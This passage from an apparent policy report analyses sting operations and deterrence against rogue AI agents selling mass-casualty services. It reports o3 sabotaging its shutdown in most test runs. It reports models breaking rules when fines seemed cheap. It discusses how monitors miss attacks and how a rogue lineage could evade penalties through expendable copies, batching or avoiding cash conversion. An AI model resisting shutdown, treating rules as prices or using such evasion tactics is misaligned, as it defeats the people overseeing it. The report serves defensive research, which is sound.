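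Hosting accounts lead more directly to hardware. A company that rents out a server knows which machine it is, how the customer paid, and when the customer logged in, and it can preserve a copy of the disk. Defenders may need to ask more than one company, because an agent's control program can run on one machine while the model that produces its decisions runs on another. If the agent uses a commercial model through a stolen access key, the model's developer can see the requests and block the key. Shutting down the whole account would harm the customer whose key was stolen.

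Model identification means determining which lineage the seller belongs to. Defenders can compare the seller's writing and mistakes with those of known models, which may narrow the possibilities but won't locate the seller. The comparison can also mislead if someone has retrained the model or told it to imitate another. The model's files are far better evidence. Identical copies of a model's weights produce the same digital fingerprint, so investigators could immediately match a seized copy against known models. Even a small alteration changes the fingerprint, and investigators would then have to compare the weights themselves to see how closely two models are related.

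These routes work best together. A payment can lead to the hosting account, the hosting company can identify the server, and the server's files can show which model was running and whom it was in contact with. Similarly, in September 2025 Polish police arrested a Ukrainian man connected to the AudiA6 group, and the devices they seized from him let investigators identify more of the people involved. Whether one captured AI copy would lead to others in the same way depends on what it had stored about them.

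Defenders also have to establish what kind of party they have found, because the right response depends on it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about a cyberattack, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, so they wanted a way to attribute the attack quickly. A sting starts with less urgency because no attack has happened, but mistaking a human criminal or a government's system for a rogue AI agent could still be harmful.

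### Cashing out

Human sellers are vulnerable when they convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because they have to deal with someone who can do it, and that person may already be working for the police.

From 2021, Anurag Pramod Murarka ran a service called ElonmuskWHM from India. He advertised on darknet markets and agreed an exchange rate with each customer over encrypted messages, according to the US Department of Justice. The customers, who included drug traffickers and hackers, sent him cryptocurrency and received cash in the mail, Gizmodo reports. The FBI identified Murarka, and the authorities approved his US visa so that they could arrest him when he travelled. The FBI then ran the service itself for nearly a year, according to 404 Media. A judge later sentenced Murarka to 121 months in prison.

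In this report's terms, the FBI had become a fake seller, of laundering rather than violence. This method has an advantage over approaching sellers one at a time, because the customers came to the FBI and each had to give an address for the cash. A laundering service also handles money from many kinds of crime. Europol linked AudiA6 to more than 15 investigations of ransomware and large thefts around the world. A defender who controlled such a service might notice an AI seller that no fake buyer had found, although the payments alone would not reveal what the seller had been paid for. But the defender would be laundering real criminals' money for as long as the operation lasted.

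An AI seller could avoid much of this exposure. Some companies already rent out processors for cryptocurrency, so a seller that needs only computing can spend what it earns without converting it. Defenders might then catch it through the hosting company. The seller would need to convert its earnings to pay people who want ordinary money, such as someone who collects a parcel or passes an identity check on its behalf. A mass-casualty job would probably require such people if it involved physical work, but might not if it consisted only of advice.

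### Who bears the consequence

Since a court can't punish a rogue AI agent, the most direct target is the running copy. Defenders can stop that copy from doing the job by switching off its server or blocking the accounts it uses. This also works as a penalty if losing the copy interferes with the system's goals.

Defenders could take the agent's money, but there may not be much left. The AudiA6 takedown froze or seized about €778,000 in cryptocurrency, a small part of the at least $10 million in profit that prosecutors alleged. Police also seized more than 80 vehicles and several properties in Georgia, where the two suspects lived. An AI seller would have spent its profits on computing it had already used, so defenders could confiscate only unspent funds and prepaid server time.

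The hosting company is subject to the law, but it will often have done nothing wrong. It loses a customer when it closes the account, and regulators could fine it if it ignored a clear warning. Pressure on hosts can make it harder for all rogue agents to find hosting, including those that don't take violent work, but it can also lead hosts to turn away legitimate customers who are hard to identify.

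If a human is behind the seller, ordinary criminal law applies to that person. He may be the real operator, in which case the seller was never strictly a rogue AI agent, or he may be a helper whom the agent pays. A helper can go to prison, and fear of prison might make helpers harder to recruit. But a helper may know very little about whom he works for, and punishing him doesn't directly affect the agent, which can look for another helper.

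### Shutting an agent down

Current work on switching off AI agents mostly concerns agents that a company still controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single off switch exists, because powerful systems run across many computers. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Both companies were watching agents on their own systems, and defenders would see far less of a seller on a rented server.

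Measures that cut off what an agent needs are more relevant. A product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, blocks the credentials an agent uses to get into other systems. Any service could do the same to a rogue AI agent by revoking credentials the service had issued, without the agent's cooperation. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would go further, with chips that stop working without a valid licence. According to Axios, the think tank says that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. An agent running on older chips would be unaffected.

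Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to an escaped and hostile AI system into two steps. Containment cuts off the infrastructure the system depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone restores these services, because the system may have left dormant copies that would start up again. The measures range from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down power grids. A single seller caught in a sting would call for the mildest measures. The framework covers catastrophic incidents but leaves out how defenders would detect a rogue system and verify what it is, which a sting might help with.

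In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI systems that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse could take about 150 detonations, which might harm people more than the AI. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and attempts to deter an AI, but said these were likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

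The AudiA6 takedown is closer in scale to what a sting on one AI seller would require. On 10 June 2026, authorities in several countries arrested the two suspects, took down 25 domains, seized more than 30 servers and froze funds. Acting all at once gave the suspects little chance to move the operation, which would matter even more with a seller that can copy itself. But the arrests came three and a half years after the first undercover transaction, and AudiA6 was still accepting customers a month before the takedown. Against an AI seller, defenders would need hosting companies, exchanges and foreign police ready before the fake buyer made an offer.

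## How stings raise a seller's risk

Shutting down one seller leaves the others in business. To deter them, stings have to make mass-casualty offers not worth accepting, even for sellers that no fake client has contacted. Whether they do depends on what share of apparent clients are fake, what a seller loses by accepting a fake offer, and what it earns from a genuine one.

### The break-even sting share

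Let v be the profit on a genuine job. Let q, the sting share, be the fraction of apparent mass-casualty offers that the seller believes come from fake buyers. Let D be what the seller loses on average when an offer it accepts turns out to be a sting. A seller that cares only about average profit accepts if:

(1 − q)v > qD

The left side is the expected gain from genuine clients and the right side is the expected loss to fake ones. They are equal when q = v / (v + D), the break-even sting share. Above that share, accepting offers loses the seller money on average.

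Suppose a job pays $10,000, and a seller loses computing, funds and future income worth $90,000 if defenders trace it. If every sting leads to that loss, the break-even share is 10%. If only one sting in ten does, D falls to $9,000 and the break-even share rises to 53%. The result would be the same if defenders traced every seller but could impose a loss of only $9,000. Attribution, meaning finding the machines and accounts behind a seller, therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty.

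| Loss if traced | Chance that a sting leads to the loss | D | Break-even sting share | Fake offers needed per 100 genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 100% | $90,000 | 10% | 11 |
| $90,000 | 50% | $45,000 | 18% | 22 |
| $90,000 | 10% | $9,000 | 53% | 111 |
| $9,000 | 100% | $9,000 | 53% | 111 |
| $90,000 | 1% | $900 | 92% | 1,111 |

The last column is v / D, multiplied by 100. It suggests one advantage over stings on common crimes, because very few people seek a mass-casualty attack and defenders would have few genuine offers to match. But defenders have to match the number of offers, which can be much larger than the number of clients. If ten genuine clients each write to 100 sellers, they produce 1,000 offers. With one sting in ten leading to a loss, defenders would need about 1,100 fake offers to deter the sellers.

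The profit v must account for the chance that a genuine job goes wrong later. A job that pays $19,000 but carries a 10% chance of a $90,000 loss is worth only $10,000 to the seller. A real attack would set off an enormous investigation, so v could be much smaller than the fee, or even negative. If it were negative, the seller would refuse the job even without stings.

Stings deter less when the fake buyer pays in advance. If the average sting costs the seller $9,000 but the seller keeps a $5,000 deposit, its net loss is $4,000 and the break-even share rises from 53% to 71%. If the fake buyer pays the full $10,000 in advance and the work costs the seller nothing, the seller makes $1,000 on the average sting, so no number of such stings would deter it.

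### What the seller has to believe

The model applies only to a seller that has something to lose, believes stings are common, expects them to catch it, and acts on those beliefs. A "belief" here is just an estimate that affects what the agent does.

Some agents have very little to lose. Wren, the iLands agent that was nearly out of funds, would have lost only five days of operation if it had been shut down. If an agent in that position stood to lose $500 and could earn $10,000, its break-even share would be 95%.

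The sting share in the formula is the seller's estimate, so stings that no seller hears about deter nobody. An AI agent can get its estimate from its training data or from what it reads while running. An agent trained before the stings began might never learn of them unless it looked for information about them. An agent could do this, since some of the agents on Tencent's servers appeared to have found what researchers had published about them.

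A seller that overestimates the risk may keep doing so, because if it refuses every offer, it never finds out which ones were genuine. A seller that accepts an offer and suffers no loss has some evidence that the risk is low, although the evidence is weak if defenders can trace only one seller in ten.

Human sellers do not always act as the model predicts. *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (Hay, 2005) describes the case of Charles Nunez, who reputedly sold explosives to gangs in western Massachusetts. In August 1995, a police informant told Nunez he wanted pipe bombs to attack a rival gang. Nunez sold him nine for $75 and went to prison for ten years. Even if he valued those ten years at only $100,000, he should have refused the sale if more than about one customer in 1,300 worked for the police. He either thought the risk was almost zero or did not weigh it.

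### Identifying offenders and deterring them

Hay, a law professor at Harvard, analyses detection and deterrence separately, because a sting that is good for one can be bad for the other. A sting used for detection tests whether the target is a criminal. Hay takes the odds that he is, based on everything else known about him, and multiplies them by how many times more likely a criminal is to take the bait than an innocent person. If the odds beforehand are 2 to 1 and a criminal is five times as likely to take the bait, the odds rise to 10 to 1 once the target takes it. This kind of sting succeeds when it catches many real offenders, so the police want targets to feel safe.

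Hay explains deterrence using the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the market for "lemons", or used cars with hidden faults. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from lemons become wary of both, so even good cars become hard to sell. Similarly, police can offer fake criminal opportunities until offenders turn down the real ones too, which means a perfectly effective deterrent sting would catch nobody.

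Hay's condition for deterrence is met when the chance of a sting exceeds v / D, the gain from a genuine crime divided by the penalty in a sting. In his example the gain is a tenth of the penalty, so at least 10% of offers must come from undercover agents. The break-even formula, v / (v + D), gives 9% for the same numbers. Hay's ratio would be exactly right for an offender who keeps the gain even when the offer is fake, such as a seller paid in advance. The two rules give nearly the same result when the penalty is much larger than the gain. They differ widely for a seller that could earn $10,000 and expects to lose $9,000 per sting, because Hay's ratio is then above 100% and no number of stings would be enough.

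Hay also points out that genuine traders can improve their offers to compensate for the risk. A client could raise the fee until the job yielded $30,000 instead of $10,000. If falling for a sting always cost the seller $90,000, this would raise the break-even share of fake offers from 10% to 25%, and defenders would need three times as many fake offers to deter the seller.

He advises police to focus stings on the people who most need deterring, because targeting people who would never offend wastes effort. The same would apply to AI agents, but defenders would first have to know which ones might accept an offer.

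### Offenders who search for opportunities

In Hay's account, an offender receives an offer and decides whether to take it. *Criminal Solicitation, Entrapment, and the Enforcement of Law* (Miceli, 2005), a University of Connecticut working paper, models an offender who must search for an offer. Its main example is a drug buyer looking for a dealer, but the algebra also fits a seller looking for clients.

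Suppose there are 100 places where a dealer might be, and real dealers are at 20 of them. A buyer who picks a place at random has a 20% chance of finding a real dealer. Police then put 20 undercover officers posing as dealers in new places. The buyer now picks from 120 places, and has about a 17% chance of finding a real dealer, a 17% chance of finding an officer, and a 67% chance of finding nobody.

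Real crimes therefore fall by a sixth even if the sting deters no one, because some buyers meet an officer when they would otherwise have met a dealer. Miceli calls this the diversion effect. The effect depends on offenders taking one opportunity at a time. An AI seller might answer many clients at once, in which case a fake job would not displace a genuine one unless the defenders shut the seller down first.

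The deterrence effect comes from the decision to search at all. Let g be the gain from a real crime, s the penalty, and p the chance that police catch the offender after a real crime. He searches only if:

g ≥ (p + y/x)s

Since y/x is the number of fake opportunities per real one, this is the same as the break-even model, with v equal to g − ps and D equal to s. With a penalty of $90,000, a 10% chance of being caught later, and one fake opportunity for every nine real ones, the threshold is $19,000, and people who expect to gain less than that don't offend.

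Raising the threshold first deters the sellers with the least to gain. If sellers also differ in what they can lose, those with little to lose carry on, and a client needs only one of them. Suppose 99 sellers would each lose $90,000 in a sting and one would lose $1,000. At a sting share of 20%, a $10,000 job would no longer be worth the risk for the 99, but it would be for the last seller, whose break-even share is 91%.

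Miceli extends the model to cover police who sometimes catch innocent people. Such mistakes weaken deterrence, because staying out of crime no longer guarantees that a person won't be caught. If someone who never looks for a criminal opportunity is half as likely to be caught in a sting as someone who does, each sting deters half as much as it would if it never caught innocent people.

This could be a serious problem with rogue AI agents, since the authorities might want to shut down any they find. If an agent loses as much by refusing a fake buyer as by accepting, it has no reason to refuse. So D should include only the extra loss from accepting. To deter mass-casualty work in particular, defenders would have to treat an agent that declines it less harshly than one that accepts, even though both run outside anyone's control.

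### Gun dealers in Chicago, Detroit and Gary

Three American cities, Chicago, Detroit and Gary, ran stings in the late 1990s on gun shops suspected of supplying criminals, and all three also sued dealers. In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster and colleagues (2006) measured the effect by counting crime guns that police recovered within a year of their sale in a shop. A gun recovered that soon has probably passed quickly from the shop to a criminal.

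The study used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether later numbers depart from it. The 46.4% fall in Chicago (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%) was abrupt, while the fall in Detroit was gradual. The same analysis of comparison cities showed no change that coincided with the stings, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

Possible reasons for the difference between the cities include Gary's lower publicity and lack of targeted enforcement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. But Gary did publicise its stings, so publicity alone did not guarantee an effect. According to the news outlet Capital B, the city's mayor presented a video with undercover footage of four suspicious purchases. In one of them, an officer admitted that he had no permit, and the clerk suggested putting the gun in his partner's name. The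 city then sued retailers and manufacturers on the basis of the stings.

Chicago also targeted the dealers who sold the most guns later recovered in crimes. Webster (2003) told a public-health conference that about 1% of licensed dealers sell most of these guns, and that the Chicago stings caught many of the top dozen making blatantly illegal sales. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses dealers, investigated them, and prosecutors charged several. Sales can be even more concentrated. In Milwaukee, one shop sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from criminals soon after sale, according to *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006).

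Gary is also much smaller, with fewer guns to count, so a real effect there would have been easier to miss. Three cities are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The Chicago result also doesn't show that the stings deterred dealers the police had not visited. If a dozen shops supplied a large share of the guns, and the stings made some of those shops stop, the total would fall even if every other dealer carried on as before. The lawsuits and prosecutions could have had the same effect. The study measured only new guns, and a criminal who couldn't get one might have bought an old one.

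Licensed dealers had shops, stock, licences and lawful customers to lose, far more than an anonymous seller would. The police also knew their addresses before the sting began, so attribution, in the model's terms, was almost certain. With an anonymous AI seller, the chance that a sting leads to a loss could be far below 100%.

Yet dealers often faced only light consequences. New York City ran a similar operation and sued 27 dealers in five states, 15 of which settled by letting a court-appointed monitor oversee their sales (The Washington Times, 2008). ATF inspectors could be lenient too. The Trace (2022) reports that they gave Blythe's Sports Shop, in the Chicago area, another warning even though its violations in 2011 and earlier warnings justified revoking its licence under the agency's own guidelines. Between 2013 and 2016, Chicago police recovered more than 130 guns that they traced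 to the shop.

Such leniency seems to have been common. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* estimates that the ATF audits only 12–40% of dealers in a given five-year period, and that most of those it finds negligent or in breach of federal law keep their licences. Before the stings, a dealer who knew this might have had little fear of losing his business. The Chicago operation may have worked partly by making this existing penalty seem much more likely.

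### How long the effect lasts

The best evidence on timing comes from shops and bars that sell alcohol to minors. *Preventing youth access to alcohol* (Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson, 2005) reports a trial that followed such businesses across several communities. The researchers arranged regular attempts to buy alcohol at 942 outlets in 20 cities, according to UF Health's *Police alcohol checks put sales to teens on ice*. State and local authorities separately carried out 959 enforcement checks. By comparing the dates, the researchers could see how an outlet behaved before and after a check that could lead to a penalty.

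In shops, a check immediately reduced the likelihood of a sale to a minor by 17%, but the reduction shrank to 11% after two weeks and 3% after two months. It lasted longer in bars and restaurants. HealthDay reports that the reduction there fell from 17% to 14% after two weeks and 11% after two months.

In shops, then, the effect halved about every three weeks. If it kept fading at that rate and each new check fully restored it, monthly checks would reduce sales by about 11% on average and quarterly checks by about 6%. Even the initial 17% reduction is a modest obstacle to a determined client. If AI sellers became 17% less likely to accept an offer, a client would need about 20% more approaches, on average, to find a willing one.

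The trial's other main finding was that checks mostly affected the outlets officers had visited and had little effect on others in the same community. This is a bigger problem for deterrence, because defenders could not contact every AI seller, so stings would need to affect those that fake buyers never reach.

Larger programmes have done better. The Community Guide's *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, a review of eight studies of stepped-up enforcement, found that sales to young-looking test buyers fell by a median of 42%, with the middle half of the results between 17% and 57%. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* reports that shops in one municipal sting programme went from refusing 70.4% of attempts to buy cigarettes to refusing 95.8%, while refusals in a comparison group rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. That programme also gave shops information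 and feedback on their results, so the test purchases can't account for all of the improvement. The two groups also started from different levels, which makes the comparison less secure.

Regular checks may sustain the effect. Newswise reports that an analysis of 11 years of South Carolina data linked a statewide programme of checks to a sustained fall in alcohol-related crashes among drivers under 21. Few police forces keep up that effort. A national survey summarised by the Association of American Universities found that the share of agencies using such checks fell from 41.9% in 2010 to 36.4% in 2019.

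All this fits the three months to a year that the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives as the usual limit for the benefits of stings. (The effect can even run the other way, since Hay cites evidence that a police operation buying stolen goods encouraged theft.)

It is unclear whether AI sellers' caution would fade at the same rate as a shop's. A shop may relax because staff leave or because weeks pass without another check. An AI agent that keeps a log could retain a record of a sting indefinitely, while one restarted from a state saved before the sting would have no record of it. How quickly human sellers relax is therefore a poor guide to how often defenders would need to repeat their stings.

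### Secrecy or publicity

Defenders who want to identify offenders should keep their stings secret, to give offenders what Hay calls a false sense of security. If the aim is deterrence, they should make it known that they run stings, so that offenders have a false sense of insecurity instead.

The effect of stings depends heavily on sellers' beliefs. Suppose there are 50 willing sellers, each with a break-even share of 10%. If they believe that 1% of offers are stings, they all accept. Defenders who approach 20 of them get 20 acceptances, while the other 30 go on serving genuine clients. If publicity raises the believed share to 20%, all 50 refuse, so defenders catch nobody and genuine clients can't hire anyone.

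A little publicity about stings may be worse than none, because sellers who believe that 9% of offers are stings still accept but have more reason to take precautions, which would make them harder to catch. Real sellers would have different break-even shares, so they would stop accepting offers more gradually as they came to believe stings were more common.

Announcing a sting does not always change behaviour. In Lithuania in 2022, researchers told store chains that underage test buyers were coming, and compliance did not change significantly, according to *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*. The shops may not have expected a research exercise to lead to penalties. A US government information sheet, *Alcohol Compliance Checks*, says that checks are thought to work best when they are frequent and well publicised and penalise the licensed business,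 not just the employee who made the sale. Punishing the running copy of an AI seller might be more like punishing the employee than the business.

Hay notes that governments also sometimes spread false or inflated rumours of stings, which offenders believe because such rumours are sometimes true. This could be effective in a market for mass-casualty attacks, where no seller knows how many genuine clients exist and so none can check a claim about what share of offers are stings. Sellers would stop believing the claim if they accepted offers and nothing happened to them.

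One compromise is to run stings secretly at first and publicise the results later, as Gary did with its footage. Defenders could announce that they had shut down sellers without revealing how their fake buyers worked. The stings would catch careless sellers, and the announcements would deter some of the others. But to keep sellers afraid, defenders would need new cases to announce, and each new case requires a seller that still accepts a fake buyer's request. If the deterrent worked completely, there would be no new cases, and sellers might begin to doubt that the stings were still going on.

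## Why copying weakens the penalty, and what restores it

If defenders shut down one running copy of a rogue AI agent, another copy from the same lineage might take over its work, much as if a gun dealer who lost his licence could reopen the next morning with the same stock and customers. The lineage would then keep most of the future income that the break-even model counted as part of the penalty.

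### The penalty for one copy

Let K be what the lineage loses along with one caught copy: the money it held, its accounts, and the computing it had rented. Let V be the value of the whole lineage, including what it would earn in future. Let s, the linkage, be the chance that catching one copy leads defenders to all the others. The expected loss per sting is then:

D = K + sV

Suppose a job brings a profit of $10,000 and a copy holds $2,000. With no linkage, D is $2,000 and the break-even sting share is 10,000 / 12,000, or 83%. Defenders would have to send five fake offers for every genuine one.

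Now suppose the lineage is worth $5 million and the linkage is 2%. The second term adds $100,000, D rises to $102,000, and the break-even share falls to 10,000 / 112,000, or 9%. One fake offer for every ten genuine ones would be enough.

| Linkage (s) | D | Break-even sting share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | $7,000 | 59% |
| 0.5% | $27,000 | 27% |
| 2% | $102,000 | 9% |
| 10% | $502,000 | 2% |

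Even a small linkage matters a great deal because V is much larger than K. But these figures hold only if every sting catches a copy. If only one sting in ten does, D falls to $10,200 and the break-even share rises to about 50%. Defenders would then need a linkage of about 20% to bring the share back to 9%.

The usual remedy for rare detection is a harsher penalty. The standard rule, given in Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the police catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. The rule fails when the fine exceeds the offender's wealth. A copy that holds $2,000 can lose only $2,000, however serious its offence. Defenders can reach the rest of the lineage's wealth only through linkage.

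Linkage will probably be low unless somebody works to raise it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that even a lawful AI agent can now create lasting, unregistered copies of itself, and that the person legally responsible for the original may not know about them. If owners can't list their own agents' copies, investigators who find one copy of a rogue agent can't expect to find a list of the others.

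### Two hundred offers

A lineage can lose everything only once, which matters when many offers arrive together. Suppose copies of the lineage described above receive 200 mass-casualty offers, 10% of them from fake buyers, and the linkage is 2%.

An average offer brings in 0.9 × $10,000 from genuine clients and costs 0.1 × $2,000 in lost copies, for a net gain of $8,800. It also carries a 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, chance of losing the lineage, an expected loss of $10,000. Accepting therefore loses an average of $1,200 per offer, because the sting share is slightly above the break-even share.

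If the lineage takes the offers one after another, its earnings end once defenders find all the copies. The chance of surviving all 200 offers is 0.998^200, or 67%. Because it doesn't always survive, it gets through an average of (1 − 0.998^200) / 0.002 offers, or about 165. At a loss of $1,200 per offer, the total loss is about $198,000.

If the lineage accepts all 200 at once, it collects 200 × $8,800, or $1.76 million. The chance of losing the lineage is still 33%, so the expected loss is $1.65 million. On average, the lineage gains about $110,000.

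The two cases differ by $308,000, which is what the lineage earns on the 35 offers it would not otherwise have reached. With these figures, accepting a batch becomes profitable at just over 130 offers.

But the gain disappears if the linkage rises from 2% to 2.2%. Catching twenty copies at about the same time could easily raise it by more than that, because investigators could compare what they found on each machine. The calculation is also based on the lineage keeping its fees. If defenders could seize the fees from all 200 jobs whenever they took down the lineage, the batch would lose about $470,000 on average.

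The lineage's attitude to risk also matters, because the average gain of $110,000 combines a 67% chance of making $1.76 million with a 33% chance of a net loss of about $3.2 million. Polinsky and Shavell note that offenders who dislike risk are easier to deter than the average loss alone would suggest, so a cautious lineage might well refuse this bet. The lineage might also never face the bet, since 200 mass-casualty offers at once would require an implausible number of clients, or a few clients who wrote to many copies.

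The example still shows a weakness in the simple model. The model calculates the break-even share for each offer separately, but a lineage that expects to lose everything soon has little reason to turn down one more job.

### What the seller is trying to preserve

The formula D = K + sV assumes that the seller acts to preserve its lineage. It might instead act to preserve its own running copy, to complete some task, or just to finish its current job. Each of these goals would give a different penalty.

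| What the seller acts to preserve | What it loses when defenders catch it | Does linkage add to the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own continuation | The future of that one copy | No |
| The lineage | K + sV | Yes |
| A long-term task | K, plus any added chance that the task fails | Only if the task needs the other copies |
| The present job | Almost nothing | No |

Copying doesn't weaken the penalty for a seller that values its own continuation. If a copy acts as though its future were worth $90,000, its break-even share for a $10,000 job is 10%, even if a thousand identical copies keep running.

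A seller with a long-term task is harder to deter. Suppose it acts as though completing the task were worth $5 million, and that losing one copy raises the chance of failure by 0.1%. D is then $7,000 and the break-even share is 59%. If a different AI system would complete the task anyway, even losing the whole lineage might matter very little to the seller.

A seller that is only trying to finish its current job has almost nothing to lose afterwards, so no realistic number of stings would deter it, though stings could still detect it.

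Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why penalties have to follow these differences. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, and the law has to find the twin who committed the crime. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so deterring them requires punishing both.

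Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it counts only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Copies with indexical goals would be separate agents with separate interests, however similar their weights.

There is a little evidence on how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. o3 resisted less when the researchers changed the prompt to tell it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. When they said that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, every model that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models extend self-interested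 concern to their copies.

That reading is possible, but the effect was small, and such a dramatic warning may change a model's behaviour for other reasons. The test also never made a model choose between its own survival and that of other copies, a choice that would settle the question.

In Ånestrand's scenario, most agents that earn money pay part of it to the people who deployed them, so some of the loss from a takedown may fall on a person. But that person can start another copy, and the agent may have been following instructions without valuing its earnings.

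### Expendable copies

A lineage that values only its survival as a whole could give its dangerous jobs to one copy and treat that copy as expendable. If the copy holds $100 and can't be used to trace the others, D is $100 and the break-even share for a $10,000 job is 99%.

Complete separation would be hard to achieve. The fee benefits the lineage only if the money, or something it buys, reaches the other copies, and any transfer could lead investigators to them. An isolated copy also can't use the others' funds or reputation, and a client taking a risk this large would probably want a seller with a track record.

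The lost income alone would not restore the penalty. Even if isolation cut the profit from $10,000 to $1,000, the break-even share would still be 91%. But if a 0.1% linkage remained, D would be $5,100 and the share would fall to 16%. Defenders would therefore gain far more by finding one surviving connection than by seizing everything the copy owned.

The expendable copy also has to agree to the arrangement. It bears nearly all the risk while the others share the profit, so if it values its own continuation, it might refuse the job or keep the fee. The arrangement works best when every copy puts the lineage first, but a credible threat to the whole lineage would also deter such copies most.

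### How AI agents respond to penalties

All of this depends on AI agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that they do, because a system that pursues a goal already adjusts its plans to obstacles and losses, and a legal penalty is another loss. They don't claim that this requires consciousness. They also built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch how models react. The simulation is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't measure how often the argument holds.

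The most detailed measurements come from an experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants choosing a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule added $2,400 to the cost.

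The researchers then varied what the assistant knew about enforcement. The small fine was $2,400 and an audit was "unlikely", so breaking the rule cost less on average than obeying it. The large fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely", so obeying cost less.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a firmly worded rule 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Another Google model, Gemma 4, fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Both models seem to have treated the fine as a price once the prompt stated it. Economists have seen the same effect in people. In the most famous example, parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine for lateness.

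Some models behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule every time, with or without the small fine. GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was unreliable under every combination of wording and fine. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of training predicted a model's rate.

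News about other offenders had a larger effect than the fine itself in some models. When the rule was worded as neutral information and enforcement was weak, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When the prompt added that a similar company had been fined, Grok complied 92% of the time, and Gemini's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the effect was statistically significant in only two models.

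These results suggest that defenders should publicise stings that caught someone and avoid publicising weak enforcement. An agent that refuses mass-casualty work outright might start to weigh the risks and benefits of accepting it if it read that stings were rare and did little harm to the agents they caught. This extrapolates a long way from choices about printer toner, and a refusal to help kill people may be much more stable than a preference for certified suppliers. The models also risked nothing themselves, because the company would have paid the fine.

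The experiment also showed a more basic limit on deterrence. When enforcement was weak, the rule was neutrally worded, and an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time. A penalty that normally deters a model may therefore fail under time pressure.

Experiments with economic games are less consistent. In a small simulation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), higher punishment costs moved agents to cooperative strategies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had groups of four agents decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund. Letting players punish one another makes people contribute more, but it did not make the agents cooperate more, whatever the size of the model.

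*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models choose to punish others. People in a comparable game had punished one another 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models punished between 0 and 0.88 times per reward, which led the researchers to doubt whether the models understand deterrence. But a player can dislike punishing others and still try to avoid being punished, so this result is weak evidence of how a seller would react to a sting.

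*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) studies how models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The models played in much the same way whether the penalties were ordinary or high. This doesn't count against deterrence, because the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, and a player that calculates averages correctly should ignore such a change. The break-even share also stays the same if v and D both double. The language of the game, English or Vietnamese, changed the models' behaviour more than the stakes did, which is more troubling. In one Vietnamese version, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the units and try to make its penalties as large as possible.

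Even an agent that tries to exploit a penalty may do so badly. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants sold goods under a reputation system that tolerated a few complaints. The researchers told one merchant to cheat without exceeding that limit, but it cheated far too often and its reputation collapsed. A seller that misjudges risk this badly might accept offers that a careful one would refuse, which would make it easy to catch but hard to deter.

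In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated theft, assault and prostitution all fell as the perceived severity of punishment rose. The model was playing human citizens, though, so the result mainly shows that it has learned how people are supposed to respond to the law.

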